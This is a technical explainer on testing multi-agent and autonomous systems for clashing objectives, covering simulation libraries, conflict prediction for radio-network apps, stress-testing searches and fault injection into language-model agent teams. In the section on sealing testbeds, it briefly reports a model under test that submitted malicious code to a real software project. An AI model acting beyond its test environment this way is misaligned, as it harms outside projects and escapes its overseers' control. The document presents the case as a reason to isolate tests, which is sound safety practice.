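Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, simulates both people and the world they act in. Its central idea, introduced in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), comes from tabletop role-playing games. Agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master determines whether the action is plausible and what happens next. The game master also advances the clock and tracks what *Doing Things with Words* (2025) calls grounded variables, such as how much money each agent has.

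If the retailer's inventory agent writes "order 500 consoles", the game master checks the budget, updates the cash and expected deliveries, and sends each agent the part of the result it could observe. The other agents then act on those observations.

Version 2 made the game master configurable in the same way as the agents. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes both as collections of components, which can combine ordinary code with calls to a language model. Several components supply context, such as memories or plans, and exactly one chooses the agent's action. An engineer who suspects that memory is causing a conflict can replace the memory component and run the scenario again.

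The engineer also chooses whether agents act in turn, simultaneously or at any time, which can determine whether a conflict appears. For example, two buyers who want the last console will both order it if they act simultaneously, but if they act in turn, the second will see that it is gone.

A language model that runs the simulated world can also make mistakes, and the agents will treat them as facts. Rules about money and stock are therefore better written in code. Release notes from Google DeepMind (2026) show that the code needs checking too. Before version 2.3.0, the library could discard an action as a duplicate if it matched one from an earlier round, and the game master would then use out-of-date information. An engineer studying two agents stuck in a loop could have attributed the loop to the agents instead of this fault. Version 2.4.0, from March 2026, added an engine for agents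 that act at any time. It also lets users switch off observations written by the language model, because these could leak information to an agent that should not have it.

Setting up a simulation can take a fair amount of programming. In *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026), United Nations University says that Concordia's standard examples, with two to four agents, take 1,100 to 1,300 lines of Python. The university says its own tool, built on Concordia 2.4.0, replaces this programming with forms and 38 templates.

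WW is the better design to follow when systems conflict through complicated software, and Concordia when they conflict through conversation. Other designs fall in between, such as Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where language-model agents negotiate but ordinary code handles payments.

### Choosing the other participants

The team should run the test with the actual systems its agent will meet, if it controls them. It will need to imitate the systems and people it doesn't control, which it can do in several ways.

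Scripted participants follow fixed rules. They take little compute to run, and an engineer can easily explain what they did, but they never try anything new. A learned participant, such as Meta's scammer bot, can find tactics nobody thought to script, though it may exploit a quirk of the testbed instead. Participants driven by a language model can bargain and misunderstand, but each action takes more compute. The team has to measure how closely any of these participants resemble real people.

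Simulated participants don't always need to be realistic. When Ahlgren and colleagues tested Facebook's Messenger app, bots that just kept messaging one another were enough to expose some faults, which showed up as a drop in the number of messages. The mix of participants may matter more than their realism. For testing a marketplace, Alshahwan and colleagues suggest a population with 10% frequent sellers. In a test for conflicts, it also makes sense to include a few participants that malfunction or bargain unusually hard.

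Recordings of real activity are in some ways the most lifelike source, but recorded participants cannot react. Suppose an engineer replaces one car in a traffic recording with the car being tested. In the recording, a van follows 20 metres behind, and both vehicles travel at 15 metres per second. The tested car is more cautious than the original driver and slows to 10 metres per second. The van continues at its recorded speed, closes the gap by 5 metres every second and hits the car after 4 seconds. Any attentive driver would have braked, so the engineer can learn little about the car from the collision.

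Recordings can also hide conflicts, because recorded drivers don't react to the tested car. If the car pushes into a gap in the next lane, the drivers there will neither brake nor close the gap to keep it out. Oscillation and escalation require influence in both directions, so they cannot develop between a tested system and a recording.

Replay works well for testing how a system responds to a known series of events. Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference*, used Meta's records of users reporting harmful posts. One bot publishes a post, another reports it and a third repeats the human reviewer's recorded decision. The test then checks whether the platform takes the same action as before, such as deleting the post. Their tool produced 39 reliable tests from about 3 million records. The bots do not need to react, because the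 test concerns the platform, which is running live.

To test for conflict, the engineer can take the starting positions and speeds from a recording, then control the other vehicles with models that react.

### What the runs cost

Suppose a test runs 50 language-model agents for 200 rounds, and each agent calls its model once per round. One run takes 10,000 calls, which cost $100 at an illustrative price of one cent per call. Repeating the run 100 times, because the agents act partly at random, takes a million calls and costs $10,000.

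This is a low estimate, and it covers only one scenario. If each agent needs three calls per round and a game master needs two more to handle each action, the total rises to $50,000. Calls also cost more if agents reread the whole history, because an average call in a 200-round run then includes about 100 rounds of history.

A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 runs, or $30,000 at the original price. Reid and colleagues recommend looking for rare failures by interfering with the system, for example by cutting off a tool, instead of repeating runs under normal conditions.

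Using smaller models for some agents can reduce the cost. Suppose only 5 of the 50 agents are being tested, and the other 45 can use a model that costs a tenth as much. The 5 tested agents cost $1,000 and the other 45 cost $900, so the total falls from $10,000 to $1,900.

Saving money with smaller models may distort the result. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so a buyer's agent that faces weak sellers in the test may get better prices than it will after release. Weak models may also cause conflicts of their own by misreading messages. If all 45 share one model, they may all make the same mistake, which would look like a property of the market. A few runs with full-size models throughout, at $100 each, would give the team a baseline.

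Whether small models trained to imitate large ones can be faithful substitutes is still an open problem, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, which describes research that the foundation wants to fund. It sets out five criteria for a testbed:

- **Scalable:** it can hold a realistic number of agents with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge.
- **High-fidelity:** it captures the behaviour of the most advanced agents, not a rough abstraction of it.
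- **Externally valid:** researchers can say under which deployment conditions to trust its results.
- **Safe and secure:** they can study dangerous group behaviour without letting it out.
- **Reproducible:** they can use it to compare different methods.

On a fixed budget the first two compete, since every dollar spent on better models leaves less for more agents.

### Deciding how far to seal it off

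The testbed has to be designed for isolation from the start, because agents that can act on a simulated world may also be able to act on the real one. In July 2026, a model in a test with internet access submitted malicious code to a real software project. The testbed should have no outside connection by default, and its passwords and payment accounts should work only inside it, because telling an agent to stay inside the test is not enough.

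Meta's bots share a platform with real users, so Ahlgren and colleagues had to prevent the bots from contacting those users, distorting the company's usage figures, or taking so much computing power that the service slowed down or crashed. Some bots can safely read real data because they cannot change anything.

Tomašev and colleagues consider the same problem for whole markets. They define a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much it and the outside economy influence each other. A crash can spread more easily through a more permeable boundary, but they argue that a completely sealed economy would be useless because the agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses at some point. One compromise is to give the agents their own currency and control its exchange for real money.

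A test before release can be sealed off more tightly than a working market because it only has to produce information. Tomašev and colleagues expect that higher-risk sectors may require this tighter sealing first. However, agents in a sealed test never meet real customers or real changes in demand. A team can bring in some real market conditions by copying real prices into the testbed each day, and saving every copy lets it repeat the run. Outgoing actions need stricter limits. For instance, if an agent has to send real emails, the mail server can refuse every address that the team does not own.

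## Predicting clashes from tests of each system alone

*PACIFISTA* presents a method that records how each mobile-network app behaves alone, then compares the records to predict which apps will clash. Testing each of twenty apps alone under ten sets of conditions would take 200 runs, while testing each of the 190 possible pairs under the same conditions would take 1,900.

The paper opens with a throughput app and an energy-saving app that both allocate a cell's resource blocks. Alone, the throughput app delivered a median of about 4 Mbps, and the energy-saving app used about 5 of the 50 blocks. When the researchers ran both, the allocation swung up and down. Throughput fell to about half of what the throughput app delivered alone, and the cell used more blocks than with the energy-saving app alone, so neither app met its goal.

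### From solo runs to a deployment decision

The method has six steps:

1. Choose the operating conditions, such as the number of phones, their movement, the radio conditions and the traffic. Fix the settings that the app does not control.
2. Run the app in a sandbox and log both its settings and the resulting performance.
3. Turn the logs into a profile. For each setting and performance measure, this holds a cumulative distribution, which gives the share of observations at or below any value. Each app has a separate profile for each set of conditions.
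4. Draw a graph with lines from apps to the settings they control, and from settings to the other settings and performance measures they affect. Two apps may conflict wherever their lines meet.
5. Measure the distance between the two apps' distributions at each meeting point.
6. Combine the distances for performance into a severity score from 0 to 1, and deploy only apps whose scores are within the operator's tolerance.

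The solo logs may not supply all the information the graph needs. Developers list the settings their app controls, but someone also has to establish what those settings affect. For example, one app may switch a base station off while another adjusts its transmit power. If the graph has no line from the switch to the power setting, the method will miss that conflict.

### Measuring the distance between two apps

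The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) distance is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions, F₁ and F₂:

K-S distance = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Suppose app A grants 10 blocks in half of its decisions and 12 in the other half, while app B grants 12 or 14 equally often. All of A's decisions grant 12 blocks or fewer, but only half of B's do. This gap of 50 percentage points is no larger at any other number of blocks, so the K-S distance is 0.5. If B granted 14 or 16 blocks instead, the gap at 12 would be 100 points and the distance would be 1, the maximum. The distance would also be 1 if B granted 40 or 42 blocks, even though the apps would disagree much more.

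The area distance takes this into account. It uses the whole area between the two curves, divided by the range of values, L:

Area distance = √[(1/L) × ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx]

When one app's curve lies entirely to the right of the other's, the area between the curves equals the difference between the apps' averages. App A averages 11 blocks. An app that grants 14 or 16 blocks averages 15, so the area is 4. Over a range of 50 blocks, the distance is √(4/50), or about 0.28. An app that grants 40 or 42 blocks averages 41, so the area is 30 and the distance is √(30/50), or about 0.77.

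The K-S distance is suited to detecting conflicts because it is close to 1 for apps that clearly differ and lower for those that overlap. The area distance is suited to measuring their severity because it keeps growing as the apps move further apart. In the PACIFISTA experiments, the first of five test apps had nearly the same K-S distance from the third app (0.98) as from the fifth (1.00), but its area distance was 0.49 from the third and 0.81 from the fifth.

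Some settings are categories, such as the rule for choosing which phone to serve next. For these, the method uses 1 minus the p-value of a chi-square test, a standard test of whether two sets of counts differ. A p-value reflects the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size, so this measure is less suitable for measuring severity.

### What the Colosseum experiments found

The researchers built their profiles on the Colosseum emulator, using a scenario based on part of Rome. Six phones were within 50 metres of a base station, which divided its capacity into three slices for different kinds of traffic. They collected at least 3,000 samples for each app and slice. For one app, they compared a profile built from about 3,000 samples with one built from more than 60,000, and the K-S distance between the two was below 0.02.

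Five of the eight test apps drew a new allocation at random every 250 milliseconds, each around its own average. Apps 1 and 2 had similar averages, to represent apps with similar goals, while apps 1 and 5 had very different ones. The table gives the results for the broadband slice, with changes in throughput measured relative to app 1.

| Apps | K-S distance, blocks | Area distance, blocks | Severity | Change in throughput |
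|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.21 | −16.4% |
| 1 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.59 | −31.8% |

The severity score is the average of two area distances, one for throughput and one for the amount of data waiting to be sent. For apps 1 and 5, the two distances were 0.41 and 0.78.

The predicted ranking of the pairs matched their ranking in the joint runs. In an eight-minute test, the researchers kept app 1 running and changed its partner every two minutes. The further apart the two apps' allocations were in the solo profiles, the more the joint allocation swung. Throughput losses also grew with severity. But all these pairs included app 1, and the severity score doesn't predict the size of the loss, so a severity of 0.59 doesn't mean a 59% loss.

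The percentages are hard to interpret. The paper introduces them as the effect of running two apps together, but later attributes the 16% loss to app 2 granting fewer blocks than app 1, which is a comparison between separate apps. The opening example also used apps 1 and 5, with a loss of about half.

Random apps are also the easiest case for solo profiles, because they ignore the state of the network and so make the same choices whether or not another app is running. The profiles' success with random apps is weak evidence that they would work for apps that respond to what they measure.

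The other three apps do respond, because their developers trained them by reinforcement learning. They share a goal but control different settings. One chooses the scheduling rule, one divides the blocks among slices, and one does both. Sharing a goal did not guarantee similar results. For broadband throughput, the area distance from the app that does both was 0.13 for the app that divides blocks and 0.27 for the app that chooses the rule.

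### Choosing a set of apps

To choose what to deploy, an operator ranks the apps by priority and sets a tolerance for severity. With a tolerance of 0.25, app 1 can run only with app 2. Raising the tolerance to 0.5 lets apps 1, 2, 3 and 4 run together, because the highest severity among them is 0.35. App 5 is still excluded, because its severity is 0.59 with app 1 and 0.55 with app 2. If the operator gave app 5 the highest priority, apps 1 and 2 would be excluded instead.

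The right tolerance depends on how much lost performance the operator can accept, which the score doesn't show directly. Scores for pairs can also miss a conflict that arises only when three apps run together. The operator can partly address this by running two apps together in the sandbox and profiling them as one. Comparing that profile with a third app's then accounts for how the first two affect each other, but it requires a joint run.

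### Why the same pair may clash only sometimes

Whether two apps conflict depends on the conditions they run under. When users request little data, the throughput app releases blocks, which also serves the energy-saving app's objective. When demand rises, the two apps compete. An operator that profiles apps only at quiet times could therefore approve a pair that fails when demand rises in the evening.

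Conditions can also differ between slices of the same cell. Apps 1 and 5 had a severity of 0.59 in the broadband slice, but no pair scored above 0.02 in the slice for urgent, low-delay traffic. That slice carried so little data that even app 1's small allocation was enough to clear its queue. With app 5, it received 94% more blocks and its queue shrank by 77%, so its users benefited from the change that harmed broadband users.

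Both distances ignore the direction of a change, so they don't show whether it is good or bad. A large distance also doesn't prove that the apps' goals are incompatible. Zolghadr and colleagues criticise PACIFISTA and similar methods for treating shared control as a conflict in itself. The severity score partly addresses this objection, since apps that share control can still run together if their score is low. But the score compares only what the apps do, and their owners might be satisfied with either result.

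A profile is also only as accurate as its sandbox. In *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026) simulated a controller that used a digital twin to resolve conflicts over transmit power. When the twin drifted from the network by 10 decibels, the controller fell short of the best possible score by 11.19, compared with 0.55 for a controller that detected the drift and returned to a setting already proven on the network.

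### Predicting the effect on performance

PACIFISTA estimates how much two apps differ but not how the network will perform when both are running. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same solo profiles to predict that performance. When two apps control the same setting, the most recent instruction applies until the next one arrives, so an app that acts more often should have more influence.

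Their predictor averages the apps' cumulative distributions, giving each app a weight in proportion to how often it acts. If app i acts every τᵢ seconds, its weight is:

wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) ÷ (sum of 1/τ over all the apps)

Suppose the energy-saving app acts every 2 seconds and the throughput app every 10 seconds. The energy-saving app acts five times as often, so its weight is 5/6 and the throughput app's is 1/6. If throughput is below 1 Mbps for 60% of the time under the energy-saving app alone and 12% under the throughput app alone, the predicted share when both run together is 5/6 × 60% + 1/6 × 12%, or 52%.

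Counting actions can give the wrong weights. If two apps each act once a second but one always acts just after the other, the first app's instructions are hardly ever in force. Brach del Prever and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights to reflect how long each instruction remains in force.

The predictor was tested on Colosseum with three phones and two apps that raised or lowered the allocation in steps of three blocks. The table shows the K-S distance between the predicted and measured distributions for the broadband slice, with zero meaning a perfect match.

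| Time between actions (energy-saving app / throughput app) | Blocks | Throughput | Data waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s / 1 s | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2 s / 10 s | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 10 s / 2 s | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The errors were much smaller when measured by the area distance, at most 0.12 for blocks and 0.03 for the two performance measures. The follow-up describes this distance without the square root, so its values may not be comparable with PACIFISTA's. The throughput predictions were useful because the K-S distance between the two apps' throughput when run alone was 0.34, at least twice the error in any row.

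The results for waiting data are less encouraging. The K-S distance between the two solo profiles was only 0.13, and a weighted average always lies between the curves it combines. The errors of 0.18 to 0.28 were larger than that distance, so part of the measured curve lay outside both solo curves, and no choice of weights could have reproduced it. Either the apps changed each other's behaviour or conditions varied between runs.

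The largest error, 0.45 for blocks, is easier to explain. The energy-saving app moves in small steps from the current allocation and always leaves enough blocks to meet users' requests. When the throughput app raised the allocation, the energy-saving app had to lower it again step by step and seldom reached the low values in its solo profile. Brach del Prever and colleagues warn that the predictions may be less accurate when apps respond strongly to each other.

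### Which apps need a joint run

*ZODIAC* proves that tests in which one app is active and the other stays at its default cannot reveal an effect that occurs only when both are active, no matter how much data the tests produce. Suppose one app alone adds 2 milliseconds of delay and another alone adds 3. Together they might add 5 milliseconds or 50, and the solo test results would be the same in both cases. Anyone estimating the combined delay from solo tests has to assume a value for the missing effect, usually zero.

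Joint runs are most important when one app reads a measurement that the other changes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, ran two such agents on working 5G software with a simulated radio link. One gave a network slice more capacity when delay rose. The other cut the cell's total capacity to remove what was spare, which raised the delay again. Neither agent caused these swings on its own. When the researchers repeated the load, the total moved again in three of five trials. Both agents followed simple fixed rules. An agent that learns or keeps a memory is even harder to profile, because its behaviour may change after the solo test.

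Apps that draw on the same limited resource should also be checked, even if their profiles match. In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) used a real radio and five phones. Three copies of one app each guaranteed a different user 40% of the cell's capacity, for a total of 120%. The distance between identical requests is zero, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Adding up the guarantees would reveal it without a joint run, but if the demands vary over time, the team has to find out whether their peaks coincide.

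Data from testing each system alone can still help a team decide which joint runs to do first. ZODIAC uses this data to search for conditions likely to cause a conflict, then checks them in a joint simulation. The rank correlation between predicted and actual severity averaged 0.48, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The predictions are accurate enough to put the more dangerous cases near the top of the list, but not to justify skipping the rest.

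## Searching for the situations in which objectives collide

After choosing which systems to run together, a team still has to find the conditions that make them clash. Ordinary runs can take a long time to reveal these conditions. If each run independently has probability p of failure, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three, which states that the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.

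After 3,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. That bound applies only to the conditions tested. If every run used light traffic, it doesn't cover rush hour. The bound also doesn't hold for 3,000 small variations on one scenario, because those runs are not independent samples of the conditions the systems will meet.

Simulated tests can easily miss a rare failure, as an example from aviation shows. ACAS X warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites a trial of one prototype in almost six million simulated encounters, where aircraft came dangerously close about once in 5,700. At that rate, a team that ran 3,000 encounters would have a 59% chance of seeing no failure. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure,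 which at 30 seconds each would take one computer almost three years.

A search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones, so it spends more of its time near trouble.

### Evolving scenarios that make systems interfere

An evolutionary search treats a scenario as a list of settings, such as each car's starting position and speed. The program runs a batch of random scenarios and scores them with fitness functions. It then swaps settings between the best ones, changes a few settings at random, and runs the new scenarios. If there are several fitness functions, the top-ranked scenarios are those that no other scenario beats on every score.

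Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures Using Many-Objective Search*, applied this method to driver-assistance features within one car. Cruise control and emergency braking can issue different commands at once, and an integration program decides which one the car obeys. The fitness functions combined three measures: how close a run came to exercising each rule in the integration program, how close the car came to breaking a safety requirement, and how close the program came to overriding a safe command with an unsafe one. On two versions of an industrial self-driving system, the combination exposed more than twice as many interaction failures as scores based on rule coverage or on safety violations alone. The override measure targets conflict specifically, since a single poor feature can also cause a car to break a safety requirement.

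*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes EVITA, a newer search for clashes between separate cars. The paper begins with a car that safely avoids a scripted vehicle. When a second autonomous car replaces the scripted vehicle, with the same start and destination, the two cars collide because each keeps adjusting to the other.

EVITA has three fitness functions:

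- **Interactions (more is better):** the number of times a car markedly changes its planned path with another vehicle, traffic light or road sign nearby to explain the change.
- **Diversity (more is better):** how far the scenario's mix of path changes is from that of the most similar earlier scenario.
- **Vehicles (fewer is better):** the number of cars involved, because engineers find small scenarios easier to debug.

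Suppose one earlier scenario produced four swerves to the left and one to the right, and another produced three to the right. A new scenario with four left and two right differs from the first by one swerve, so its diversity score is 1. A scenario with no swerves and five cases of braking is √(4² + 1² + 5²), or about 6.5, away from the first and √(3² + 5²), or about 5.8, away from the second. Its score is the smaller distance, 5.8.

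None of these functions includes collisions. Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier search whose fitness functions reward collisions and traffic violations directly. On a simulated city street with Baidu's Apollo driving software, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 different types, and DoppelTest found 30 of 4 types. EVITA also found more types on all five highway and suburban maps, where the cars used software other than Apollo. They suggest that a search rewarded for violations keeps finding violations it has already found.

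In each experiment all the cars ran the same driving software, so the results show how a design interacts with copies of itself. Cars from two manufacturers might misjudge each other in other ways, and a team would need both companies' software to test this.

### Finding the most likely path to failure

Almost any system fails if enough goes wrong at once, and a developer learns little from a collision that needs five freak events. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. A learning program controls the surroundings and chooses a disturbance at each step, such as a turn by one of the pilots. Its reward has three parts:

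1. At every step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
2. If the run ends in failure, it receives a large bonus.
3. If the run ends safely, it loses points in proportion to the miss distance, which is how far the aircraft were from each other at their closest.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the paths that end in failure, the one with the highest reward is the most likely. Suppose one near-collision needs two manoeuvres that each have a probability of 0.1, and another needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of 0.001. The logarithms total −4.6 for the first path and −6.9 for the second, so the first has the higher reward. Before the program has found any failure, the miss distance guides its search, because a pass at 600 feet loses fewer points than one at 2,000.

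Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which stores past choices as a branching tree, returns often to promising branches and occasionally tries neglected ones. The method must control the simulator's random numbers but does not need access to the system's internal workings. It is therefore useful when a supplier will share a finished program but not its code, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the ACAS X prototypes.

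The researchers defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none.

One of the three-aircraft failures was a conflict in the coordination between aircraft. The aircraft exchange messages in pairs to determine which climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from the other two normally stays level while they go around it. In a few encounters, all three received contradictory messages and the system gave them all the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. A two-aircraft test could not have revealed this. The ACAS X developers already knew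 of the problem and were working on it.

A variant called differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators side by side and rewards failures that occur in one but not the other. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and, with the roles reversed, 39 on which only TCAS failed. The same setup would suit a search for conflicting objectives. One simulator could run the systems together and the other could run one of them alone, so that only failures caused by the combination were rewarded.

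*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) later applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's route. The method again found more failures, and more likely ones, than the alternatives it was compared with.

### Making rare events common, then correcting for it

Neither kind of search shows how often a failure will happen. Importance sampling does, by making dangerous events more frequent in the test and giving each result a weight to compensate. If a run has probability p in real conditions and q in the altered test, its weight is w = p/q. The estimate from n runs is:

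Failure rate = (1/n) × (sum of the weights of the runs that failed)

Suppose another driver cuts in front of the tested car in 1 of 10,000 real journeys, and the car crashes in 10% of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is 1 in 100,000. The team makes a driver cut in during half the test runs, and gives each of those runs a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 runs there are about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Ordinary simulation would have taken about five million runs to produce 50 crashes.

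The team has to know which events are dangerous before it can make them more common. Suppose the car also has a fault that occasionally causes a crash when nobody cuts in. Runs without a cut-in have a weight of about 2, so a single such crash would add 2/1,000 to the estimate and make it about 200 times as high. If no such crash occurred in the 1,000 runs, the estimate would look precise but be far too low. The estimate also depends on how often the team assumes drivers cut in. If they cut in ten times as often as assumed, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate.

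When many vehicles act over many seconds, people can't easily choose which events to favour. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extended an existing sampling method to sequences of decisions so that a program could learn which to favour. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) started from records of ordinary driving and trained the surrounding traffic to make adversarial manoeuvres. Because nearly all driving is uneventful, they removed moments irrelevant to safety from the training data. They then tested a real car on physical tracks among simulated vehicles, and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extended the technique towards adaptive test environments.

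This kind of test treats the surrounding cars as opponents, so it measures the safety of only one car. To measure how often two companies' cars obstruct each other, a team would leave both cars' behaviour unchanged and vary only how often events such as lane closures or sudden braking ahead occur around them.

### Searching when the failure is a matter of values

A program can easily recognise a collision but not an unfair outcome. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electricity distribution policy that favours richer areas at peak times and leaves poorer ones more exposed to power cuts. Its method, developed at MIT with the defence company Saab, searches for test cases that matter to a particular group of people.

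One search method uses two statistical models. The first predicts measurable outcomes, such as cost, from a scenario's settings, and the second predicts how much a stakeholder would like those outcomes. To train the second, a language model reads a written description of the stakeholder's priorities and repeatedly chooses between two sets of outcomes. The program then selects the next scenarios to simulate using a score that adds the information they would provide to each model to the rating the stakeholder would probably give them.

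In one experiment, each scenario was a plan to install local energy sources on a standard model of a power network, with 40 settings to choose. The simulator measured the plan's cost, the evenness of its voltage, its resilience and its coverage of rural or underserved areas. The researchers told the language model to prioritize coverage first and cost second. They compared their two-part method with random sampling, two methods that learn a boundary between better and worse cases, and a single model that predicted preferences directly from the settings. The single model beat random sampling on a small network but failed on the larger one, while the two-part method scored highest on both. Across the experiments, the two-part method produced up to twice as many optimal test cases as the alternatives.

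"Optimal" here means a high score on a formula the researchers wrote to imitate the stakeholder's preferences, so the search looks for what the stakeholder wants. It will look for harm only if the instructions describe it. They did so in a second experiment with a firefighting drone, where the language model favoured scenarios with high chemical damage and a high risk of the fire spreading.

The concern that poorer districts could be left exposed motivated the work, but the paper does not report finding a real policy that does this. The closest result comes from a search run for two stakeholders, one who cared about cost and one who cared about coverage. The first stakeholder's best plan was cheap but covered underserved areas poorly, and the second's was expensive. Comparing the plans shows where the stakeholders' objectives conflict and gives them something concrete to discuss.

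The method needs a complete list of measures at the start. If nobody thinks to measure power cuts by district, the search cannot find a plan that concentrates the cuts in one district. According to MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*, the researchers still need to study whether the test cases help people make real decisions.

### Injecting faults into agent teams

The quickest way to create difficult conditions for a team of language-model agents is often to break something deliberately, which engineers call fault injection. Reid and colleagues list faults to try in their 2025 report. The table shows four of them applied to the retailer's agents from earlier.

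| Fault | One way to create it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instructions | Tell the inventory agent to hold three months of stock and the cash-flow agent to allow one | Whether either agent reports the contradiction or works round the other |
| Delayed messages | Hold back delivery notices for a day | Repeat orders for goods already on their way |
| Missing or malfunctioning member | Stop the pricing agent from replying, or have it quote last month's prices | Whether the others chase it and check its answers |
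| Scarce resources | Halve the daily credits for a shared software service | Whether urgent tasks still get done |

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tampered with messages between agents across 100 tasks, including web administration and software repair. About 80% of the runs with a fault failed. Of the failures with complete records, 21% gave no immediate warning. That share was 76% when a message arrived with part of its content missing, and zero when the final handover of evidence failed to arrive. An absent message stops the work, but an agent may accept an incomplete one and carry on. A test that only cuts connections will therefore miss the faults that are hardest to notice in use.

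The structure of the team made a large difference. When agents worked in a chain or under a single supervisor, about 3% of the faulty runs succeeded. A third arrangement gave the evidence a second route to the agent making the decision, and 53% of its faulty runs succeeded. Almost all of this advantage came from runs where the fault was in the final handover to that agent. The arrangement did no better when the original request went missing, because then there was no evidence to send by either route.

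An earlier study, described in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), appears to contradict this. Its researchers put mistakes into agents' answers and found that a hierarchy lost the least performance, 5.5% compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. The two studies tested different faults, which may explain the different results. A supervisor can correct a wrong answer but cannot check one that never arrives. A team should test both kinds of fault before choosing its structure.

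An agent that answers the wrong question can do more damage than one that doesn't answer. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 1,000 decisions that depended on facts held by other agents, and made one of those agents unreliable. That agent might report an April clearance when asked about March, leave out a figure, or ignore the first request.

| Model | Accuracy with reliable colleagues | Colleague answers the wrong question | Colleague ignores the first request |
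|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1% | 45.5% | 51.9% |

All three models would pass a test with reliable colleagues. In more than half of the wrong-question cases, GPT-5.6 Sol did not request a correction.

There is less evidence about contradictory instructions and scarce resources. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) introduced disruptions in settings where individual and group interests conflicted, and found that people coped with them clearly better than agents built on GPT-4. That model is several generations old, so a team should repeat such tests with the models it plans to release.

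Choosing faults from a record of real failures also helps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes working through an existing list of 14 ways agent teams fail. For each one, the engineer takes a correct message from a clean run, alters it to show that failure, and replays it at a handover between agents. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of tool faults on incidents from 1,774 public code repositories. Because people report some kinds of incident more than others, it recommends using the result as a stress test and not as a certificate.

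### How a search can mislead

A search is rewarded for any failure it finds, whether the cause is a fault in the system or an error in the simulator. If the simulated brakes respond too slowly, the results will be full of rear-end collisions. Simple checks remove the least realistic scenarios. EVITA discards those in which a car starts off the road, too close to another car, or with no legal route to its goal. In its worst run on the city street, only 29 of 490 scenarios were invalid. An engineer has to replay the remaining failures and check whether each event could happen. Adaptive stress testing makes the replay easy because it saves the random numbers needed to reproduce the run.

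Even a search for likely failures can return implausible ones. Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found required a pilot to steer against the system's instruction before obeying it, or to climb suddenly towards a passing aircraft. Their simulator left out the traffic alerts that would have warned the pilots earlier, so these events were even less likely than calculated. Developers could make ACAS X intervene sooner to prevent such near-collisions, but pilots would then receive more unnecessary alerts in ordinary flight.

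An engineer can also blame the wrong cause for a failure. Suppose a team injects a false stock figure, the inventory agent orders too much, and the team concludes that the agent ignored the correct figure in the warehouse log. *SSCBench* (2026), which examined 1,191 runs with injected faults, points out that this conclusion holds only if the correct figure was visible to the agent before it first used the false one. If the agent opened the log only after placing the order, it failed to check the figure in time, which calls for a different repair.

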